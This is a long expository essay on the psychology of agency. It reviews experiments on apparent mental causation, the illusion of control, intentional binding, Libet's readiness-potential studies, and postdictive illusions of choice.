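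These participants reported more control over the hands than others did, although they had not moved. But Nahmias notes that the difference was only about one point on a seven-point scale, and the average stayed below three. So people generally did not feel that they controlled the hands. This may still fit Wegner's theory. The participants knew that the arms belonged to someone else, so the exclusivity condition failed and the theory would predict only a weak feeling.

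Nahmias suggests a harder test, in which an experimenter could numb participants' arms and secretly hold them still while somebody else's arms made the movements the participants were attempting. He expects that people would say they had moved their arms but, like Christina, would lack the full feeling of moving them.

People can also make the opposite mistake and credit someone else with their own actions. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand of a person with a communication disorder at a keyboard. Many helpers have believed that the other person was typing, but Wegner and Wheatley cite studies that traced the messages entirely to the helpers.

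To study this in the laboratory, Wegner and Valerie Fuller asked students to place their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, with another person's fingers resting on top. They told the students to sense that person's slight muscle movements and press the keys for them. The students then heard easy questions, such as whether Washington, DC, is the capital of the United States. The other person, who was working with the experimenters, heard no questions. The students still answered correctly 87% of the time, so they must have been using their own knowledge. Yet they attributed 37% of the influence over the answers to their partner.

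This is good evidence that exclusivity matters. The students had the answer in mind and pressed the key themselves, but they felt less responsible because they believed the answer could have come from another source. They still took some of the credit.

### A card nobody chose

Wegner once worked the joystick of an arcade machine in a toy shop, trying to make a monkey jump over barrels, before he realised that the game was only playing a demonstration. He took this as an example of thinking he was doing something that he was not doing at all. Reimer reports that the philosophers Timothy O'Connor and Sven Walter reply that Wegner really was moving the joystick. In the terms used for the customer's tea, "I did it" was true of the hand movement, and his only mistake was to think "I controlled the result".

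Magicians produce the second kind of error on purpose. In the Criss-Cross force, the card the magician wants you to take starts on top of the deck. You lift off as many cards as you like and put them on the table. The magician lays the rest of the deck across them and briefly distracts you with a question. She then lifts off the upper packet and tells you to take the card underneath, as if you had cut to it. That card was on top of the deck from the start, so you would have ended up with it wherever you had cut.

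Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, tried this on 30 people in a university café. With another 30, they reversed the packets so that each person received the card they had actually cut to. Before looking at the card, everyone rated how much control they had had over it, from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged about 47 across both groups, with no detectable difference between them. Only two of the 30 people who received the forced card worked out that their cut had made no difference.

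The experiment cannot rule out a moderate difference in felt control, because its margin of error extends to about half a standard deviation in either direction. A rating of 47 is also not very high. In interviews, people said they gave low ratings because they could not see which card they were getting or because the experimenter had told them which one to take. In that sense, nobody in either group could control the result. People whose cut was effective did determine which card they received, but they could not use the cut to get a particular card, such as the queen of hearts.

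Pailhès and Kuhn also asked 91 magicians why the trick works. The magicians rated the delay and the distraction highest, but leaving both out made no difference. In another experiment, Pailhès and Kuhn numbered the backs of the cards so that anyone could follow the top card through the trick. Five of 30 people then saw through it. When the experimenter skipped the cross and just pointed to the old top card, 14 of 30 did. Most people apparently expected to receive the card they had cut to and did not check. Those who realised what had happened reported less control, which suggests that their ratings of control measured something relevant.

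Other tricks influence the choice itself. A magician can riffle through a deck, showing one card slightly longer than the rest, and ask a spectator to pick one in her mind. Pailhès and Kuhn cite a study in which 98% of people picked the intended card and still felt they had chosen freely. Toida observes that the spectator in such a trick still settles on a card herself, although the magician has made one card much more likely. Her report "I chose it" can therefore be true even if she is unaware of the influence.

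### When an action and its effect seem closer together

Ratings depend on how people understand the question, so researchers have looked for ways to measure the sense of agency without asking about it. The most popular is intentional binding. In the usual version, someone watches a fast-moving clock hand and presses a key, which sounds a tone a quarter of a second later. She then reports where the clock hand was when she pressed the key or heard the tone. *Decoding time from space* (2026) explains that people usually place the key press later, and the tone earlier, than when either happens alone, so the action and its effect seem closer together in time.

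In 2002, Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras reported that when people moved a finger voluntarily and a tone followed, they perceived the movement and the tone as closer together in time than they were, an effect called binding. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger move involuntarily, the two seemed further apart. This suggested that binding depends on intention, and many researchers began to treat a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

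Later experiments have made this doubtful. Toida lists one in which the same effect appeared between a machine's action and its result, and others that found no difference between voluntary and passive movements. In Roselli and colleagues' study, people also showed binding when they watched a computer-controlled button go down by itself and then heard a tone. Roselli and colleagues interpret this as a "vicarious" sense of agency over what the computer did. A simpler interpretation is that people expect causes and effects to be close together in time, whether or not anybody acts.

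The second interpretation has support from *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (Tanaka, 2024), which tested 76 people online and compared twelve mathematical models of their answers. Models in which people first infer whether the key press caused the tone generally did better than models in which they always combine the two times. The best explanation for the shorter interval was that people expected the tone to follow immediately. People could have the same expectation about events other than their own actions, such as a falling domino hitting the next one.

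Some results still connect binding to agency. *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* (2026) found that people who gazed into a mirror until they felt detached from themselves showed less binding and reported less agency. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026), Woolford and Suzuki asked people to steer a cursor to a virtual button alone, with a computer or with another person. People who reported more agency showed stronger binding when they steered with another person, but not when they steered with a computer. On average, though, binding was no stronger with a person than with a computer or alone. They conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict what will happen.

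Other recent studies suggest the opposite. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) reports that binding weakens as people learn a task, although people who perform better usually say they feel more in control. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) did not reproduce binding in virtual reality. At the longer delays, the interval seemed shorter after passive movements than after active ones. The researchers inferred that their participants lacked an implicit sense of agency, but the result could equally mean that binding does not measure it.

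Didion and colleagues measured binding and also asked people whether they had caused an outcome. Participants pressed a key, a computer's voice said "left" or "right", and a character in a simple game moved that way to win or lose points. In one condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. In both conditions, binding appeared between the key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the character's movement. However, participants mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they had not if the computer had chosen it.

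The judgements followed participants' actual control but binding did not, which also makes it harder to treat binding as a direct measure of the feeling behind the report "I did it". Binding may measure something that contributes to that feeling, such as the belief that one event caused another.

A 2025 experiment, *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, examined an earlier step, from intention to action. A participant used a brain–machine interface, which turned brain activity into hand movements by stimulating the muscles. Movements the participant intended seemed to happen about 170 milliseconds earlier than movements the researchers triggered at arbitrary moments. Blocking an intended movement made the intention seem to have come about 200 milliseconds earlier. So intentions and actions may also seem closer together in time. This is closer to the subject of Wegner's theory,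 but it is again unclear whether the effect reflects agency or any apparent cause.

### How often is "I did it" false?

Experimenters have had to go to some trouble to make people claim actions they did not perform. They need a second person who secretly makes the right movement, a thought that comes to the participant a few seconds before it, and a situation in which signals from the participant's own body give little information about who acted. The helping-hands study had the first two, but participants could feel that their own arms were still, so few can have been convinced. The I Spy study had all three, and the students' ratings still stayed near the middle of the scale.

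It seems easier to make people feel they didn't do something they did than to make them feel they did something they didn't. In the nineteenth century, people at séances rested their hands on a table and felt it move by itself. Michael Faraday showed in 1853 that they were pushing it. In both these séances and facilitated communication, several hands were in contact, the movements were too slight to notice, and people strongly believed that the cause was elsewhere. These mistakes happened outside the laboratory to people with healthy brains, so the conditions for them are unusual but not artificial. Sharing the steering of a car with a computer, or moving a heavy sofa with a friend, could produce milder versions.

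None of these studies measured how often such mistakes happen in daily life, but most everyday actions lack the features that cause them. When the customer lifts her cup, she has signals from her own arm, she meant to lift it, and nobody else's hand is on it. The comparator model and Wegner's theory disagree about which of these produces her feeling that she lifted it, but under either theory the feeling is almost certainly correct.

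## How far do people overestimate their control?

A person can be right that she pressed a button and wrong that the button did anything. Her nerves tell her a good deal about her finger but nothing about the wiring. To find out how often people make this mistake, psychologists need a measure of how much control they really had. The usual one is contingency, the difference that an action makes to the probability of an outcome:

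Contingency = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

This is 1 when the outcome always follows the action and never happens without it, 0 when the action makes no difference, and negative when the action makes the outcome less likely. It is 0.8 for the café customer whose order raised her chance of getting tea by 80 percentage points.

### A button that does nothing

Suppose a woman has 80 chances to press a button, presses it 40 times, and sees these results:

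| | Light comes on | Light stays off |
|---|---|---|
| She presses | 30 | 10 |
| She does not press | 30 | 10 |

The contingency is 30/40 − 30/40 = 0, so she has no control at all. But the light has followed her press 30 times and failed to follow it only 10 times, much as it would if the switch worked but was slightly unreliable. To discover her mistake, she has to compare those trials with the 40 on which she did nothing, when the light came on just as often. If she wants the light on, though, she may press on almost every trial. If she pressed on 76 of the 80, she would see about 57 successes and have only four trials to compare them with.

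*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments in which people see a connection between their actions and an outcome when there is none. They do this more readily when the outcome is frequent and when they act often. People are usually good at detecting a real connection, according to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*.

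The size of the error varies widely from person to person. Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues (2015), in *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, asked 127 people to try to make a computer ping by pressing the space bar. In one condition, it pinged on 75% of trials whether or not they pressed, and in another on 25%. They then rated their control from −100 (pressing totally prevented the ping) to 100 (total control). Ratings were higher when pings were frequent, but even then the median was only 3. The lower half of the group averaged about −13 and the upper half about 43, so many people saw that they had little or no control while others greatly overestimated it. In a second experiment with 324 people, the median was 13.5. In both experiments, people on average credited the pings more to their surroundings than to themselves.

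### Choosing a lottery ticket

The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" for an expectation of personal success higher than the odds justify. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), she predicted that people would become overconfident in games of chance that resemble games of skill, for example by involving competition or choice.

In Langer's best-known study, which Clark and Wohl (2021) describe, office workers paid $1 for a lottery ticket, which was a card with a football player's picture on it. Twenty-seven of them picked their own card, and the experimenter gave each of 26 others a card matching one of those picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. The choosers asked for $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96. Ten of the choosers and five of the others at first refused to sell at all.

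The prices do not show what anyone thought the odds were. People may have picked a player they liked and wanted to keep the card. They may also have expected to feel worse about selling a winning ticket if they had picked it themselves. The effect has also been hard to reproduce. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 paper by Anton Kühberger and his colleagues, who tried and failed four times to reproduce it.

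Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) say in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that they began their research expecting a robust effect. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and registered their plans in advance. In each experiment, some people chose a number, colour, box or chocolate, while others received one at random. In the first nine, choosers felt no more likely to get a good result than the others. In one of these, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of a 50-cent bonus on a number from 1 to 6.

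Klusowski and colleagues used two lotteries to check whether bets were sensitive enough to pick up an illusion of control, and found that choosers did bet more when they had real control. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet an average of 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so that choosing was a real advantage, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20.

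Four later experiments found a small difference between people who chose and people who didn't. In one, participants estimated the chance that their box, out of three, contained a dollar. Those who had chosen their box gave an average of 35.6%, and those who hadn't gave 32.1%. About three quarters of participants gave the correct chance, so the difference came from a minority who thought some boxes were luckier than others.

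Such a minority can produce a difference even if choosing has no effect on what anyone believes. Suppose that 30% of people think from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance, and everyone else thinks the boxes are equal. Given a choice, the 30% take the middle box, and the average estimate among choosers is

(0.7 × 33.3%) + (0.3 × 50%) ≈ 38%.

If a computer assigns the boxes instead, these people get the middle one only a third of the time, and average confidence stays at 33%. Average confidence is five points higher when people choose, which looks like an effect of choosing even though nobody has changed their mind.

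Klusowski and colleagues tested this explanation by asking some people for their estimates before they had a box. A third of these people in one experiment, and about a quarter in another, thought the boxes were unequal, although the instructions said they were equal. In the first of these experiments, choosing did not raise the estimate people gave their highest-rated box, which averaged about 40% among those who had not yet chosen and 38% among those who had.

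Klusowski and colleagues found strong evidence that choice alone does not cause an illusion of control, at least when little money is at stake. They did not test whether competition, familiarity or taking an active part causes one.

### Are depressed people better judges?

In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported that mildly depressed students judged their control more accurately than other students. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* explains that the students could press a button or leave it alone, and then saw whether a light came on. After 40 trials, they judged how closely pressing the button was connected to the light coming on. When students had no control and the light came on often, those who were not depressed tended to overestimate their control, but the mildly depressed students did not. Psychologists called this "depressive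 realism", and some concluded that a degree of illusion is part of good mental health.

However, people who always say they have no control will be right whenever they have none, so a test of their judgement should also check whether they recognise control when they have it. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) tested psychiatric patients with major depression and found that they underestimated control they really had. They were less likely than other people to overestimate control when they had none, but largely because they thought they had received fewer rewards.

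Depressed people may also press the button less. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* proposes that this passivity explains the original result. A student who often doesn't press the button sees fewer presses followed by a light, and has more chances to notice that the light comes on without a press. On this explanation, she has better evidence than the others but isn't necessarily better at judging it.

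The original finding now looks doubtful. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, tested 246 online workers and 134 students and found no depressive realism. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, the online workers with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, and among the students depression made little difference.

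### A computer that ignores mistakes

A driver or a computer user acts continuously and cannot easily compare what happens with and without an action. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, studied this situation by asking 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. Each key tap turned the dot 10 degrees, clockwise with one key and counterclockwise with the other. The dot responded after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and longer delays made it much harder to steer.

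On half of the 60 trials, the computer secretly helped by ignoring any command that would have turned the dot away when it was heading roughly towards the square. It ignored 31.5% of key presses at the shortest delay, 43.5% at the middle one and 50.4% at the longest. Wen and colleagues estimated that this reduced the students' actual control by about 42%. Yet at the two longer delays, the students reached the square faster with help and rated their control over the dot higher. At the shortest delay, help made no detectable difference to their speed or ratings. Only one student noticed that the dot was not responding to many commands on its way to the square.

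Wen and colleagues conclude that the students inferred control from success. But the students did not rely on success alone. With help and a 400-millisecond delay, they performed at least as well as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, yet rated their control lower. They also seem to have noticed the delay, and to have given more weight to success when the delay made it hard to match the dot's turns to their own key presses. One would expect this if the brain weights each cue by its reliability.

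The 42% figure is the share of commands the dot did not follow, which is not quite the same as how far it failed to do what the students wanted. With a long delay, a student can easily press a key once too often and regret it before the dot turns. If the computer ignores the extra press, the dot follows her key presses less closely but moves closer to where she wants it to go. Her higher rating is not obviously a mistake if she means only that the dot went where she was trying to send it. It would be a mistake if she thought she could have sent the dot somewhere else just as easily, because the computer would have ignored many of her attempts to turn it away from the square.

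### A wish for control, or a guess from success?

Many psychologists have explained the illusion of control by people's desire to feel in control, which leads them to exaggerate how much control they have. But *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* points out that the illusion also appears when nobody's self-esteem is at risk. For example, people who only read about patients recovering after taking a fake medicine can come to believe that it works.

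Another explanation is that people treat success as evidence of control. In 1975 Langer and Jane Roth found that people who won more often early in a series of coin tosses thought they were better at predicting the tosses. Eben, Chen and colleagues later reproduced this result online in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*. The effect was smaller than they had expected, according to the entry *Heads I win, tails it's chance* in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

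Failure has a similar effect in the opposite direction. Roberts, Hastie and Todorov (2025), in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, asked more than 12,000 people to predict fair coin tosses and then estimate how many of another 20 they would predict correctly. In two of the five experiments, people tossed a real coin. The right answer is always about 10, but each extra correct guess raised the estimate by between 0.7 and 1.2. Unlucky people expected to do worse than chance, and their estimates were further from 10 than lucky people's. A desire to protect their sense of control is unlikely to explain this pessimism.

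Motives may still play a part. When the coin was virtual, people who had guessed very badly were more likely to doubt that the tosses were random than people who had guessed very well. But overall, Roberts and colleagues' results suggest that the illusion of control is half of a broader habit of expecting the future to resemble the past.

This habit makes sense as a shortcut because people seldom get exactly what they were trying to get unless their efforts helped. *Illusions of Control* describes a similar "control heuristic", in which people judge their control by whether they intended the outcome and whether it seems connected to what they did. Both are usually good clues, but they also suggest control over a light that comes on by itself three quarters of the time. The error can be useful. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, people who felt more control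 over a light kept trying for longer when rewards became rarer.

### People underestimate control too

Nearly all these experiments tested people who had no control. Nobody can believe they have less than no control, as Collins (2016) notes in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, so their estimates could only be right or too high. If nine people correctly answer 0% and a tenth answers 50%, the average is 5%, and the group appears to have an illusion of control.

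In *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) tested people who had a lot of control as well as people who had little. Collins describes an experiment in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People overestimated their control when it was low, underestimated it at 85%, and were accurate only when every click worked.

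Gino and colleagues explain this by imperfect information. A person who is unsure how often her clicks worked has to rely partly on a prior guess, which is often somewhere in the middle. Suppose her prior guess is 50%, and she gives it a weight of 0.2 and what she saw a weight of 0.8. The invented figures below compare her with somebody who adds ten points, up to a maximum of 100.

| Real control | Adds ten points | Mixes evidence with a guess of 50% | What Gino and colleagues found |
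|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | Too high |
| 15% | 25% | 22% | Too high |
| 85% | 95% | 78% | Too low |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | About right |

At low levels of control, the two people make similar errors, so an experiment with a useless button cannot distinguish them. At 85% control, they err in opposite directions, and the results match the person who mixes evidence with a guess. A general wish to feel in control would raise estimates at 85% too. The last row fits the mixture less well, but someone whose every click works has little to be unsure about and may not need the guess.

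These data call for caution because Francesca Gino, who has been accused of falsifying data in other research, handled all the data files for this paper. She has denied the accusations. After they were made, her collaborators examined their joint papers in a project called Many Co-Authors, which records her role in this one. Don Moore reports there that a new, preregistered replication of one of the three studies largely reproduced the original results.

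Imperfect information does not explain everything either. Msetfi and colleagues' scale allowed errors in both directions, yet people still gave higher ratings when pings were frequent. They seem to have used success as a clue, which would matter most when they had little other information. The two explanations therefore complement each other, and neither requires people to be biased towards thinking they are in control.

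### The choice behind the result

People's errors in these experiments were about whether they controlled the result. Langer's office workers may have misjudged their chances in the lottery, but those who said they had chosen their own cards were right. The students who steered the dot did press the keys, and they were trying to reach the square. Any mistake they made was about what happened after the key press, whereas somebody who feels she is moving another person's hands is wrong about whether she is acting at all.

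A false belief about control can help explain a real choice. Matute and colleagues observe that back pain often goes away without treatment, which makes it easy to credit a useless remedy. A man who takes a worthless pill on Monday and feels better by Friday may wrongly believe that the pill cured him. If he takes another the next time his back hurts, that is still his choice, and he probably makes it because he thinks the first pill worked.

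## Does the feeling of deciding come after the decision?

The café customer might say that she settled on tea just as the waiter reached her table. She could be right about what she chose but wrong about when. In a well-known series of experiments, brain activity leading up to a movement began before people were aware of wanting to move. Some scientists concluded that the brain makes a decision before the person becomes aware of it.

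### Libet's clock

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked college students to watch a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds, so each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds. The students waited for one full turn and then flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions, the experimenters told them not to plan the movement but to let the urge "appear on its own". After each movement, the students said where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

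Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before voluntary movements that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered in 1965. To bring it out clearly, Libet and colleagues averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time, lining them up at the moment the muscle became active. Five students provided these averages:

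| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planning | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series without planning | 535 ms |
| Reported urge to move | 204 ms |
| Reported awareness of actually moving | 86 ms |

In most of the unplanned series, the build-up began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. In five others it began later, only 87 milliseconds before the urge. But in each of the 37 series, the build-up came first on average.

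Libet and colleagues also tested how well the students could use the clock by giving them weak electrical pulses on the hand at unpredictable times and asking when they felt each one. The students' answers were about 50 milliseconds too early on average. Correcting the reported times of the urges for this error moves them to about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which widens the gap.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "evidently 'decides'" to start the movement, or at least to prepare for it, before the person is aware of any decision. They left two possible roles for conscious control. Students sometimes felt an urge to move but stopped themselves, so a person might be able to veto a movement in the last fifth of a second. They also said their evidence did not rule out that people consciously start actions when they deliberate first.

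### From the timings to "the brain decides first"

The timings show only that a brain signal starts before people say they felt an urge. To conclude that the brain decides before the person does, and that this is how people generally make decisions, one has to assume four more things:

1. The start of the readiness potential marks a decision to move.
2. The urge the students reported was their awareness of that decision.
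3. They reported its time fairly accurately.
4. Other decisions work like the decision to flex a wrist at no particular time.

Having an urge to move may not be the same as deciding to move. The experimenters described the experience to the students as an "urge", "intention" or "decision", and most students preferred "urge" or "wanting". If they could have an urge and let it pass, they may have decided to move only after the urge appeared. Most later research has concerned the other three assumptions.

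### A threshold and some noise

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the brain has not decided anything when the readiness potential begins. Their model has four steps:

1. The instruction to move at some point soon raises activity in the brain's movement system to just below the threshold for moving.
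2. Activity also leaks away as it accumulates, so the instruction alone does not push it over the threshold.
3. Random fluctuations carry it up and down.
4. When one of them takes it over the threshold, the brain commits itself to moving, and the movement follows about 150 milliseconds later.

If *x* is the level of activity, its change in each small step of time Δ*t* is

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*.

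Here *I* is the push from the instruction, *k* is the leak, *ξ* is random noise and *c* sets the size of the noise. Schurger and colleagues used *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, *x* would settle at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22, where the push and the leak balance. This is below the threshold, so the person would never move. The noise typically moves *x* about 0.1 above or below that level, so *x* crosses the threshold before long.

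This explains the slow build-up as a result of how researchers average their recordings. Suppose a river rises and falls at random and floods a road whenever it gets high enough. If you average the records of the hours before each flood, you get a smooth rise that ends at the height of the road. The river often rose nearly as far and then fell again, but the average leaves out those rises because no flood followed. This can make it look as if something had been driving the river towards the road. Similarly, when researchers average the recordings leading up to each movement, they leave out the fluctuations that did not lead to one.

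Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people. They set the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving. With the same parameters, the model reproduced the shape of the readiness potential very closely until the last 150 milliseconds before movement.

Schurger and colleagues also tested a new prediction by playing a click at random times and asking people to press a button as soon as they heard it. If activity fluctuates constantly, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. As predicted, a signal of the same kind as the readiness potential was stronger in the half second before the click when responses were fastest. People could not have been preparing to respond to a click they did not expect. Schurger and colleagues excluded the 4% of trials on which people said they had been about to move anyway. The fast responses were also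 not concentrated late in the trials, when people might have been readier to move.

Libet and colleagues had already considered such a random process in 1983, and argued that something would still have to bias it at the moment the readiness potential began. In Schurger and colleagues' model, however, the push is constant throughout the trial, and nothing special happens when the average starts to rise. The decision comes when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is almost exactly when the people in their experiment reported the urge. On this account, those reports were about right.

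The model may still be incomplete, and Schurger and colleagues say they have shown only that the readiness potential could come from random fluctuations. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared people who chose when to skip ahead in a dull waiting task with people told to skip. Brain recordings became more alike from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but especially before the ones people chose. The model reproduced this only when the researchers assumed that the noise shrinks before a self-chosen action, which suggests some consistent preparation. The start of the readiness potential can no longer be assumed to mark a decision, but a recent review, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, goes too far in treating Libet's causal interpretation as refuted and the readiness potential as an artefact of averaging.

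### Charities and buttons

If random fluctuations produce the readiness potential, it should be weaker or absent when people have reasons to prefer one option. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues tested this in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019) by showing 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks, participants pressed a key to choose which charity to give $1,000 to. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed.

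Participants took an average of 2.3 seconds to make deliberate choices, which mattered, and 1.0 second to make arbitrary ones, which did not. The deliberate choices matched participants' earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time, and the arbitrary ones 52% of the time, which is about chance. A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices but not the deliberate ones. The longer time taken over deliberate choices does not alone explain this difference, which remained when Maoz and colleagues compared the deliberate choices of faster participants with the arbitrary choices of slower ones.

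The evidence that the two kinds of choice differ is stronger than the evidence that deliberate choices have no readiness potential. The first analysis of whether deliberate choices have one was inconclusive. In a second analysis, which measured the signal against a different baseline, the data were about three times as likely if there was no readiness potential as if there was one. An analysis of the signal's slope, which does not depend on the baseline, also supported the absence of a readiness potential. Even so, five of the 18 people showed a reliable downward slope before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones.

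These results make it risky to generalise from wrist movements to choices people make for reasons. But they do not show that conscious thought determined which charity got the money, because unconscious processes could also make that choice without producing a readiness potential.

In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues reported using brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press. According to Ota (2020), in *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, predictions based on signals from seven seconds before the moment people said they had chosen were right 60% of the time. Because the scanner's signal lags behind brain activity, the activity may have begun up to ten seconds before that moment.

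The predictions from the scanner were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recording a choice between two equally likely buttons takes one bit, and a prediction with 60% accuracy reduces this only to about 0.97 bits. A slight leaning towards one button, which the person could easily go against, would be enough to produce such a result. Schurger and colleagues suggest that these early leanings may be random fluctuations. Mylopoulos and Shepherd note that most writers on Libet's experiment think it reveals an early bias at best.

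Some evidence does suggest that the early activity relates to a particular movement. Ota mentions a 1999 study by Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer in which people freely chose which hand to move. Activity specific to the chosen hand began 400 or 500 milliseconds before the reported decision. But this activity could reflect a leaning toward one hand rather than a completed choice.

### Working out when one decided

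Libet's argument also depends on people's reports of when they decided, which they read from a clock. Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, tested these reports by playing a beep between 5 and 60 milliseconds after people acted. The beep was a false cue that the action had happened later than it had. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided, and at every delay except the shortest, they placed the decision after their muscles had started the movement. A sound that came after the action should not have changed these reports if people perceived the moment of decision directly.

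In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on a video screen. When the picture lagged by 120 milliseconds, they reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than without the lag. Banks and Isham concluded that people largely infer when they decided from when they seem to have acted.

People may infer when they acted or decided by subtracting a usual delay from the time of a later event. An unusual delay would then mislead them until they got used to it. Matute, Cubillas and Garaizar (2017), in *Learning to infer the time of our actions and decisions*, found a similar pattern in students who pressed a key and heard a tone either immediately or half a second later. On average, the students placed the key press 11 milliseconds too early when the tone was immediate and 81 milliseconds too late when it was delayed. In another experiment, the tone also affected when people said they had decided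 to press. Participants in both experiments gradually learned to adjust their estimates.

These shifts are too small to account for all of Libet's 350-millisecond gap, but they show that people can unknowingly misjudge when they made a decision. Libet's test with pulses on the hand could not detect such errors because it measured how well people time a sensation, not an intention. Libet and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way to check when an urge appeared.

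People also do not seem to construct every experience of intending after they act. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, point out that electrical stimulation of certain brain areas during surgery can give patients an urge to move a body part that stays still. Ota describes a patient in a similar study who reported "a desire to lick my lips". These patients had no movement from which to infer the urge. Perhaps people can detect that they intend something but still have to estimate exactly when the intention began.

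### The circle that turns red

The brain also uses later information when it times and locates events in the outside world. *Postdiction* (Shimojo, 2014) reviews cases of the effect it is named after, in which a later event changes how people perceive an earlier one. Suppose someone taps you twice on the same spot on your arm and then once further along, at equal intervals of less than a fifth of a second. You will feel the second tap as closer to the third than it was, so your brain cannot have settled where you felt it until the third arrived.

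*A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice* (Bear and Bloom, 2016) tested whether the same thing can happen with choices. People saw five white circles and tried to quickly pick one in their heads. Between 50 milliseconds and a second later, a randomly chosen circle turned red. People then said whether they had picked that circle, picked a different one, or not had time to pick.

Since the computer chose at random, people who had already picked should have matched it 20% of the time. They claimed to match it more often than that, mainly when the circle turned red within about a quarter of a second. Suppose they claimed the red circle 30% of the time at a short delay. It would have to have influenced only one choice in eight, because

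(1/8 × 100%) + (7/8 × 20%) = 30%.

Scientific American's *What Neuroscience Says about Free Will* explains how this could work. Information takes time to reach awareness, so the brain can respond to the red circle before the person consciously sees it. She would then believe she had made her choice first.

If people simply enjoyed claiming a correct guess, they should do so more often at every delay, not just the short ones, as Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *The postdictive effect of choice reflects the modulation of attention on choice*. Unsure participants who pressed "yes" or "no" at random would also claim more correct guesses than the 20% expected by chance, since they would say "yes" half the time. To address this, Bear and Bloom repeated the task with only two options, where random answers would match chance exactly, and the effect remained.

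A subtler bias could depend on the delay. Suppose the red circle matches someone's choice on 20 trials out of 100. She says "yes" on all 20, but on 33 of the other 80 she claims she ran out of time instead of saying "no". Researchers exclude those trials, so she appears to have matched the circle on 20 trials out of 67, or 30%. The excuse is most believable when the circle turns red quickly, so this bias could produce the effect without the circle influencing any choice.

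Shen and colleagues' own results make this less likely. In their first experiment, 25 people chose between two circles that both changed colour at once, one of them to red. At the shortest delay, people said they had run out of time on 38% of trials, so they had many chances to use the excuse selectively. But they did not say they had chosen the red circle more often at short delays. In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues flashed bars beside one of the circles as the colours changed, and the effect returned when the bars were beside the red circle. The effect seems to depend on something drawing people's attention to one circle while they are still choosing.

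The effect could still be on memory. Someone might pick a circle before the change but not yet have stored her choice securely, so that the red circle replaces it in her memory. Attention could plausibly influence either the choice or the memory of it. If it influenced the choice, she is right that she chose the red circle but wrong that she chose it before it turned red. If it altered her memory, she did choose beforehand, but she chose a different circle.

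The effect also requires a minimum delay. *A reexamination of postdiction within a free-choice task* (Mizuhara, Muto and Nittono, 2019) found it at delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds but not at 17.

*Bear and Bloom* (2016), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, suggests that the whole notion of having chosen freely may be a confabulation that the brain adds after the action. But the effect fades at longer delays, when people have had time to finish choosing, so it gives no reason to think that a customer who settled on tea a minute ago only imagines having done so.

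### How wrong can the time be?

People cannot reliably report, to within a fraction of a second, when they made a decision. They can place it after the movement it led to, or before an event that influenced it. But a report like "I decided before the waiter came" allows a much larger margin of error, and none of these experiments suggests that people often get such reports wrong.

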